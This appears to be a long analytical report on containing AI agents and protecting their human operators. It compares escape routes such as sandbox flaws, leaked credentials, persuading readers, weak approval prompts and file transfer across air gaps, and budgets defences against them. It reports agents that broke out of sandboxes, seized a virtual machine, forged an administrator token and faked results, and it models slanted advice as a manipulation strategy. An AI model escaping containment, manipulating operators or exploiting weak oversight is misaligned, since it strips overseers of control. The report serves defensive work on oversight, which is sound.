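|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed sandbox with one package service | A flaw in the service | One large incident | Fairly high |
| Agent with open internet access | Exposed credentials, then outsiders | Two incidents | Moderate |
| Text-only system read by a few people | The readers | Persuasion trials and games; no direct test | Moderate for the ranking, low for any rate |
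| Coding agent whose user approves each action | The approval step | Approval records and one test | Fairly high that approval is weak, moderate that it is the weakest point |
| Isolated network with manual file transfer | A file that a trusted program opens outside | Analogy | Low |

An agent in a sealed sandbox can send requests to the package service all day without a person seeing most of them. At OpenAI, agents found at least three previously unknown flaws in that service besides the one they used to reach the internet in July. On 9 July one agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked that attempt, so the agent went through the package service instead.

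Human attackers also tend to go around a strong sandbox. Web browsers run each site's code in a sandbox, and *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google's threat analysts, examined the escapes that attackers used in 2025. All of them targeted the operating system or hardware underneath, and none relied on a general flaw in the browser's sandbox. A developer assessing a sandbox's strength should therefore examine whatever it is connected to. OpenAI's case can't show how persuasion would have compared, because its agents had no engineer to talk to.

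An agent with open internet access has no need to escape, and AISI reports that none of its agents tried to. Exposed passwords and keys are probably the easiest channel for such an agent to use, because there are many to find and logging in with one looks like normal use. In May, well before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents found six exposed Hugging Face tokens during unrelated work.

Outsiders are probably the next easiest channel to exploit, and the bottom row of the first table fits them better than the middle one. A stranger who spots a deception can refuse, but can't stop the run and usually doesn't know there is one. AISI's agent considered continuing under a new identity when a member of the public challenged its harmful code. The q for outsiders can therefore be very low even if most of them are hard to fool. Evidence from two organisations isn't enough to be sure that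 credentials rank ahead of outsiders, and the order probably depends on the task.

A text-only system is close to the sealed Oracle of the boxed-AI argument. It has so little software to attack that the most likely way out is, almost by definition, through the reader, unless someone copies the system's answers into a program that runs them. The persuasion trials don't show how often a reader would give in.

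The formula suggests that slanted advice is a greater danger than blunt requests. Suppose the system never asks for anything forbidden and only slants its advice, so that each exchange has a 0.002 chance of getting a reader to do what it wants and a 0.0005 chance of raising an effective alarm. Its chance of success is 80%, after 400 exchanges on average, compared with 20% for the bold approach. These odds are untested, but a few readers could get through 400 exchanges in weeks.

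The user's approval is meant to be the barrier for the coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a test with dangerous commands, testers blocked 143 of 1,053, or about 14%, according to the software site Hyrax, which summarises Anthropic's data. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

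If every refusal ended the effort, a dangerous command would still get through 86% of the time, and 95% of the time late in a session. In practice, refusals may rarely end the effort. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another path when a user says no. So q is well below the refusal rate, and the agent's chance of success is higher than 86%.

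Many approval prompts also give users too little information to judge a command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most prompts in released products show a raw command on a single line. If the command runs a script, the user approves whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. A few reports involved both.

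If a tired user approves an accurate prompt, the sorting rule used here counts that as human error. It counts as human-targeted compromise if the agent disguises a command to get the approval, but the figures suggest that an agent would seldom need to. Users can also defend themselves by interrupting the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. The approval step may not be the weakest point, because an agent may never trigger a prompt if it writes a file in its own folder that the user's editor later runs.

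A sandbox can replace some human approvals, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring. Each configuration change is another chance to leave something open by mistake. A developer who replaces tired approvers with a sandbox therefore shifts some of the risk from mistaken approvals to mistaken configuration.

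On an isolated network, people carry files out by hand, so an agent gets one attempt per transfer. With one transfer a week and the first table's values for a technical search, it gets 52 attempts a year and has about a 5% chance of succeeding in that time. Isolation therefore works partly by limiting the number of attempts. An agent might get around this limit if the network holds a copy of the program that will open the file outside. It could then test files against that copy unseen and would need a person to carry only the one that works.

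An attacker doesn't have to deceive the person carrying the file, since moving files is that person's job. At Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents uploaded a dataset that made the company's server disclose credentials when it processed the file. This is only an analogy, because the agent worked over the internet, where it could see the result and adjust. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, probably crossed a similar gap on USB drives, but people designed it. There seems to be no published test of an AI agent against this design, and persuading someone to skip a scan might be easier.

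### Do stronger walls push models towards people?

The text-only system leaves people as the main channel to attack because its designers have removed almost all the others. Some argue that this happens with any strong containment, and that each improvement to the software makes the operators a more attractive target. Others reply that models now find unknown flaws so readily that attacking the software will remain easier.

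Böhme and Moore's (2010) "iterated weakest link" model supports the first view. In each round the attacker takes the cheapest route, the defender may close it, and the attacker moves to the next. When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases without the physical card rose sharply. The cloud intrusions, where exploits are rare and voice phishing leads, look similar. If developers can repair software but can't repair people in the same way, people should be the route that remains after enough rounds.

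Attackers who are skilled with exploits also target people. Charrier and colleagues attributed five zero-days to North Korean groups in 2024 and none in 2025, when North Korean workers continued to get jobs under false names. Some of the groups' exploits may have gone undetected or unattributed, but these groups clearly target both software and people.

However, attackers who meet a barrier often change only the part of their method that it blocks. Microsoft began to block macros, small programs inside Office documents that criminals had long used to deliver malware. The email security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. The attackers still deceived people by email but attached other types of file instead. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre also saw this shift and considered it almost certainly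 a response to Microsoft's changes (NCSC, 2022).

Attackers who use zero-days made a similar shift. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted in 2025, far below their share in 2021 and 2022, while business software and network equipment reached a record 48%. Google's analysts take the drop in browser zero-days as a sign that making browsers harder to attack has worked, though they say attackers have also become better at hiding. OpenAI's agents shifted less, finding another flaw in the same service after staff blocked the known routes.

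Research on ordinary crime is another reason to doubt that blocked attacks simply reappear elsewhere. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder, such as better locks or lighting. Crime moved elsewhere in 26% of the observations, and in 27% the benefit spread to places or targets the measure did not cover. Where crime did move, the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the reduction where the measure applied.

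An agent that finds one channel blocked may give up instead of trying another, depending partly on its training. OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent, and it rarely gave up on a task. In Anthropic's Siren tests, most models stayed inside their containment when their instructions told them to stop and report what they lacked. Displacement to other channels should therefore be strong with the first kind of agent and weak with the second. Developers can influence this tendency as well as the strength of the containment.

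Even complete displacement can leave a developer safer. Suppose an agent can either search quietly for a software flaw or approach a person who readily reports such attempts, and it picks whichever is more likely to succeed. It chooses the search and succeeds 91% of the time. The developer then makes flaws a hundred times harder to find, and the search's chance of success drops to 9%. The agent now turns to the person, who is no easier to persuade than before, and succeeds 20% of the time. The share of escapes that go through people has risen from none to all, but the chance of an escape has fallen by more than three quarters.

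So the dispute is partly about two different quantities, and the factual disagreement is over how fast developers can lower p for the technical route. They can use the same models to look for flaws first, and OpenAI plans regular automated attacks on its own systems. Once a flaw is repaired, no agent can use it, whereas an engineer has to resist each new attempt at persuasion. But a new version of the software can bring new flaws, and in July 2026 the agents were ahead. The technical route is probably still the easier one out of sandboxes connected to large, complicated services. Where developers have reduced the connections to a few simple ones, the argument that agents will target people next is much stronger.

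Developers can't be sure in advance which case they are in. In Böhme and Moore's model, the attacker knows what each route costs and the defender only estimates it. With moderate uncertainty and 25 possible threats, a defender who had to choose protections only once covered 12 threats and earned a 31% return on security spending. A defender who could respond to attacks started by covering nine and earned 53%, because the attacks showed where protection was needed. That result fits card fraud, since each successful attack in the model costs only 2.5% of the asset's value. It fits containment poorly if a single escape could do great harm, or if an operator persuaded by the AI never realises it, so that the defender learns nothing about the weakness.

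### How far breach statistics apply to AI

Breach statistics are only a partial guide to the routes a contained agent would choose, because criminals choose theirs for different reasons. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, argue that criminals who attack the public in bulk don't simply look for each victim's weakest point. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally get a criminal into its owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost more than it brings in. Many weaknesses go unused because nobody can exploit them profitably on a large scale.

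The weakest-link picture fits a contained AI better than it fits a criminal with millions of potential victims, because the AI faces a single developer's boundary and lacks the criminal's reason to ignore a weakness that works on only one person. Effort per person is also less of an obstacle for the AI. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates attacks that take about the same effort however many users they reach from those that need work on each victim, and finds that the second kind is worthwhile only against unusually valuable targets. An agent that talks to the same five engineers all day has already done much of that work.

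On this reasoning, attacks on people might be more common among contained AIs than among criminals. But an agent's foothold inside the network and its skill at finding flaws are reasons to expect the opposite. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so there is no sound way to adjust Mandiant's or Verizon's percentages to forecast attacks by AI.

Some findings from breach investigations, such as that employees leave passwords in shared files, should still apply to AI because they concern how organisations work, not what attackers want. A developer can use them as a checklist of openings to test, without assuming that an AI will use those openings in the same proportions as criminals do.

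The AI record is too small to give its own proportions of attacks on people and attacks on software. One of the three test setups behind the known 2026 intrusions led to an attack on people. If those three were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. METR has documented a larger set of 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If all 44 were independent escapes and 15 had targeted people, the range would narrow to roughly 20% to 50%. But an agent that fakes a result has not necessarily crossed any boundary, so fewer than 44 cases bear on the choice of channel.

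## How much to spend on defences around operators

Nobody knows how often a contained AI would try to get past its limits through the people who run it, so a developer has to budget for protecting them without a reliable estimate. But the developer can find out who these people are and what each of them can do alone. What a person can do alone limits the damage they can cause if they are deceived or careless, however often the AI tries.

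### From a list of people to a budget

The list should include everyone who can widen the AI's limits, approve its actions, dismiss an alert about it or stop a run, and anyone who can give those powers to someone else. For example, a help-desk worker who can reset the administrator's login can in effect change the egress rules. The list should also include any outside testing company that sets up the sandbox, since six of the eight known incidents of 2026 happened in one such company's tests.

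The list gives, for each person, whatever they can do without anyone else's agreement. Permission settings are a better source for this than written policy, because a policy may require two approvals while the software accepts one. Doing nothing also counts, because if a run continues when nobody answers an alert, anyone on call can let it continue by not answering.

The developer then ranks the entries by how much damage each could do and how easily it could happen, through deception or by mistake. How easily deception could cause it depends on how often an approach works compared with how often somebody reports it, as in the cost model for channels. Most of these numbers will be guesses, but writing them down at least lets colleagues dispute specific ones.

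Each further hour of work should go to the defence with the highest value of

damage × (chance before − chance after) ÷ hours of work.

Defences overlap, so after adding each one, the developer has to recalculate how much risk the others would remove. Software repairs can go on the same list as defences around operators, so there is no need to reserve a fixed share of the budget for people. The developer should stop working on operator defences when the next hour would remove more risk elsewhere.

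### A team of five

Suppose an administrator, a manager, two engineers and a security analyst run coding agents in a sealed sandbox. The administrator and the manager can each open an outside connection. The engineers start tests, approve the agents' commands, and take turns with the analyst answering alerts. The numbers below are invented. A damage score of 100 means an agent has escaped onto the internet.

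| What goes wrong | Who can cause it alone | Damage | Chance in a year | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test starts with the sandbox open by mistake | Either engineer | 100 | 15% | 15 |
| Someone dismisses a correct alert | Engineers, analyst | 60 | 20% | 12 |
| Someone opens a harmful connection | Administrator, manager | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Someone approves a harmful command | Either engineer | 10 | 60% | 6 |

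The team then estimates what each defence would cost and how much of the loss it would remove.

| Defence | Hours a year | Loss removed | Removed per 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager gives up the right to open connections | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Automatic check before each test that the sandbox is sealed | 40 | 12 | 3.0 |
| Alerts stop the run, and two people must agree to resume | 60 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Second approver for new connections | 30 | 3 | 1.0 |
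| Automatic review of commands | 80 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Yearly awareness course | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With about 100 hours, the team would take the first three measures and lower its expected loss from 43 to 17. Removing the manager's permission ranks first by a wide margin, because it takes an hour and the manager rarely uses the permission. It also halves the risk that a second approver could remove, so adding one now ranks below stopping on alerts. While two people could open connections, a second approver would have removed 6 points for 30 hours of work, or 2.0 per ten hours.

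Small changes in the guesses can also reorder the list. If the team put the administrator's chance of opening a harmful connection in a year above 7.5%, instead of at 5%, the second approver would again rank above stopping on alerts, and above 15% it would also rank above the sandbox check. Nobody can estimate such a chance that precisely. When two defences score about the same, the team might prefer the one it can test. It can test a sandbox check by deliberately leaving a connection open in a harmless trial.

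As many people as possible should have the right to stop a run. If only the administrator has it, the agents can carry on while the administrator is on a plane. Giving it to all five people costs almost nothing, and the worst likely result is a few hours of lost work.

The formula has a weakness when a single failure could do irreparable harm, because it treats a 1% chance of a disaster as equal to a certain loss a hundredth of the size. A team facing that risk could first decide which actions no single person may ever authorise, and use the formula only for the rest of the budget.

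### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many routine requests tend to stop reading them closely, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve nearly every permission prompt but reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits before starting work. Inattention doesn't explain all of this gap, since users may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach. Many users also switch prompts off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, often one broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off entirely.

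Fatigue explains only part of the problem. Even early in a session, the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed about five in six dangerous commands, so showing fewer prompts of the same kind would help only a little.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) also found that fewer prompts didn't make people stricter. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who were asked about every action blocked 60% of the overreaching actions. When a model let the harmless-looking actions through and asked about only ten, people blocked 54%.

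Participants who wrote standing rules in advance did worst, blocking about 40%. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the assistant asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the comparison is imperfect. Participants felt equally in control under all three designs, so an operator's sense of control is a poor measure of protection.

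Wording prompts clearly may help more than showing fewer of them. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the price, and people blocked far more overreach than Anthropic's testers, who saw commands. The people and tasks in the two studies differed too much to credit the wording alone. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether an action can be undone, with an extra confirmation if it can't. It also warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, which is a problem for any software that uses past approvals to learn what a user wants.

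Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review an agent's actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers were most likely to approve access to the internet, outside services or connected tools without close review, and this is the access an agent in a sandbox would most often need. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

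Software can take over many of these decisions. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, compared with about 16 if they had matched their overall rate. Using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. The commands that get past the software seem to be ones people also find hard to recognise, so human approval after an automatic check may add much less than it appears to.

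Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have cared more. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The product also returns to manual approval after the check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. For high-risk work, pausing the agent at that point would be safer, because the check has already flagged its actions as suspicious and users review poorly late in a long session.

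### Defences against deception

Each of the main defences protects against some ways of using an operator and leaves others open.

| Defence | How it helps | Where it fails | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | One deceived person can't act alone | Both approvers rely on the same misleading summary | Calculation and expert advice |
| Checking through a separate route | The operator sees facts the agent can't edit | Under time pressure, people skip the check | Individual cases, one survey |
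| Phishing-resistant login | A stolen password is useless by itself | A persuaded operator logs in normally | Known mechanism, individual cases |
| Short-lived credentials | A key found later no longer works | The agent uses it at once or can issue new ones | Individual cases |
| Fewer, clearer requests | Operators can give each request more attention | Even attentive people miss dangerous commands | Two experiments, mixed results |
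| Easy reporting | One suspicious person can protect everyone | Requests from a familiar agent seem normal | One large phishing trial |
| Training | People may recognise known tricks | People forget it or are too busy to apply it | Three large trials, little effect |

Two-person approval depends on how reliably each person catches dangerous commands. If one tester catches 13.6% of them, two testers working independently catch about 25%, falling to about 10% late in a session. If each reviewer catches 80%, two catch 96%. A second approver is therefore of little use on a stream of routine prompts and most useful for a few important decisions, such as opening a network connection, that people have time to examine. The approvers also need to decide separately, because a colleague who hears "I've checked it, can you sign off?" is mostly approving the first person's judgment.

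Checking through a separate route makes approvers' mistakes more independent. Suppose an agent says it needs a connection because a software package is missing. The request form could list the packages the build failed to find next to that explanation, using a log the agent can't change, so the engineer could compare the two in seconds. In the survey, developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands, without close review. These developers may be more careful in general, but inspecting changes also gives them something concrete to check.

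A hardware security key works only with the genuine site, so an operator fooled by a fake page can't give an intruder everything needed to log in. If the system also requires a touch of the key for each important approval, an agent that has taken over an operator's computer can't easily approve its own request. Neither measure helps if the operator wants to approve the request. The procedure for replacing a lost key needs equal protection, since criminals already phone help desks to get login checks reset.

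Short-lived credentials would have made many of the passwords and keys found in CISA's tests useless. They do less against an agent that tries a key within seconds of finding it, and they fail if the agent can issue new ones. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI found a stored signing key, the secret a service uses to mark its access tokens as genuine, and created a new administrator token. Removing access that nobody needs is more reliable. OpenAI took the shared login for its package service away from new research jobs, and Anthropic cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data.

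Easy reporting helps only if a report leads to action. An engineer who finds an agent's request odd should be able to pause the run and report it in one step, without first proving that something is wrong.

General awareness training has the weakest support, as the large phishing trials showed. Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful with agents either. In the survey, 70% of developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. Awareness probably doesn't cause carelessness, but the result gives little reason to put more time into general training. Rehearsing one specific decision, such as refusing an urgent request to lift a limit, might work better, though none of these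 studies tested it.

### Mistakes that nobody induced

Many of the changes the developers made after the 2026 incidents address honest mistakes. Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. It also asks them to confirm that the exercise has a solution, and to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision, with orders to stop and report if it gets out.

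Anthropic's rules also cover how testers word the limits. If somebody leaves a connection open, "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and the model may conclude that whatever it finds online is simulated. "You should not access the internet" remains a valid instruction in that case.

Such checks are worth doing because configuration mistakes are common. When Anthropic scanned its recent test runs, it found that models had made use of various sandbox misconfigurations, though none of these cases compromised an outside system. Checking that the sandbox was sealed would not have been enough in AISI's case, because AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for a test instead of granting it by default, and is adding real-time monitoring and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

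Alerts also need a default response. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, its responders understood the alert correctly but let the test continue. The new rule would have required them to pause the test, 11 days before agents got back online in July. This is an extrapolation, because the rule is part of a newer system that monitors models' reasoning, while the June alert came from a network tool.

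OpenAI says that this newer system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company now knows what to look for. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and they then have 30 minutes to decide what to do, so an agent could have up to an hour after detection. The attack on Hugging Face took much longer, but a faster one might be over within that hour. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

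Anthropic's monitor for its own cybersecurity tests blocks the suspicious action and ends the task before alerting a person. This removes the chance that a tired responder lets the run continue, but every false alarm ends a run unnecessarily. In the example of the five-person team, 60 hours a year would cover slightly more than one false alarm a week, at an hour each. If false alarms were ten times as common, stopping runs on alerts would fall to the bottom of the list, and the team would do better to improve the monitor first.

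Someone also has to decide when a stopped run may start again. OpenAI's agents were back online a day after testing resumed in July, and the company now plans to specify who may pause or isolate a system and who may approve its return. Requiring two people to agree on a restart, as in the example, adds little work because restarts are rare and usually not urgent.

Dismissed flags are harder to deal with because they arrive in large numbers. Anthropic's automated monitors flag training environments that are broken or that reward cheating, and a person then judges each flag. By the spring of 2026, problems were arriving faster than staff could fix them. The company stopped all changes to these environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of those in use, and now kept flagged environments out of use by default until somebody fixed them. Reviewers still wrongly dismissed some flags.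 Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissal, but it hasn't published how many dismissals were wrong.

Having a second person review every dismissal could overload a team that is already behind. Reviewing a random sample would take less time. If 10% of dismissals are wrong, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one wrong dismissal, and the team could use the result to decide whether a full second review is worth paying for. The second reviewer should judge each flag before seeing the first reviewer's reasons, because one persuasive explanation can mislead both.

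### Human routes in earlier security advice

Most of these measures are older than the incidents. A report by the American research organisation RAND (2024) examined how companies could keep thieves from copying model weights, the learned numbers that make an AI model work. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to attack, in nine groups. Five of the 38 fall under "human intelligence", including bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired. The report lists social engineering separately, as a way to obtain credentials.

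Six of RAND's 38 entries cover attacks through people, but the number of entries in a category doesn't measure its importance. Physical attacks have seven, including a military takeover. The experts disagreed much more about the feasibility of attacks through people than about that of ordinary hacking, although they generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

RAND then described five security levels, each meant to withstand a more capable attacker. Level two, against professional hackers who make a moderate effort, includes hardware security keys, regular staff training and practice phishing attacks. It doesn't cover insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Level three covers insiders and criminal syndicates. It requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code, allows nobody to keep permanent access, and uses software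 to enforce security rules wherever possible instead of relying on people to follow them. It also limits the number of people able to copy the weights to 20.

Level three also requires an easy way to report security risks to leadership. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. So there was often something to report, but the finding doesn't show how many harmless employees would have aroused the same suspicions.

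The levels reflect expert judgment about what a company needs, and RAND didn't measure how much risk each measure removes. Their order also suits preventing theft better than containing an AI. A company that works through the levels first protects itself against outsiders, but an AI agent starts inside, with legitimate access. For containment, second approvals and rules enforced by software should come early, while the monthly search of the premises for hidden devices, also a level-three measure, can wait.

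Later work gives people more weight, partly because it is about protecting different things. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers the know-how behind better models, which a researcher can give away in a short conversation. It calls the attack surface "broad and human-centered", and its main principle is compartmentalisation, where each person knows only what the job requires. The equivalent for operators is to give each person only the permissions the job requires, because an attacker can't persuade them to use permissions they don't have.

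The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) is helping to draft a standard for the highest of RAND's security levels. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists five working groups, including one on personnel security. CISA has revised its guide to insider threats, which RAND had recommended as a model, for the first time since 2020. The new edition covers AI manipulation and the accounts that machines use, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026).

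### Software first, people first, or limits on each person

Some developers would spend on technical limits first, because seven of the eight known incidents were technical and software repairs last. AISI came close to this view after its own incident, warning that in several cases safety had rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The argument fits agents that work for long periods without human contact, whether in a sealed sandbox with a package service or with open internet access. Operators matter there mainly because they configure the system and respond to alerts, so the budget for operators should go to checks and defaults that prevent mistakes.

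Others would protect people first, arguing that a persuaded operator with enough authority can undo every other layer. This makes most sense for a text-only system, where the few people who read its output are the most likely way for it to escape, but it also makes sense for protecting secrets that employees know. Training shouldn't be the first step, though. A developer could instead rotate the readers, or have someone who has never talked to the system check its important claims against other sources. Both are cheap, but nobody seems to have tested how well they work against a persuasive AI.

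A developer can also use technical limits to restrict what any one person can authorise. For example, the software might block a new connection until two people approve it. The same rule protects against deceived, careless and bribed administrators. Requiring two approvals suits sandboxes that a few administrators control. It also suits coding agents if it covers only major steps, such as releasing software or adding a connection. For ordinary commands, a sandbox and an automatic check are better. Clear rules about the sandbox also help, as they did in Anthropic's Siren tests.

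Such limits have drawbacks. Whoever administers the two-person rule could switch it off, so changing the rule must also take two people. RAND warns that an override button or another way into the files can make the rule meaningless. Shared control can also slow an emergency response, as it did when Binance tried to cancel the thieves' permission. Developers can avoid most of this delay by requiring two people to widen a limit but only one to tighten it or stop a run.

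In a very small team, the second approver may be a friend at the next desk who has the same deadline. A developer could then ask someone from another team to approve the few decisions that would do the most damage. One half-hour request a week would take 26 hours a year, slightly less than the 30 hours in the example.

Limits on each person's authority help least with a text-only system. Its answers can slowly lead a reader to a bad decision that the reader is authorised to make alone, so no second person has a chance to refuse. The developer can still require two people to approve the most serious decisions that readers make on the system's advice, but it has to identify those decisions in advance.
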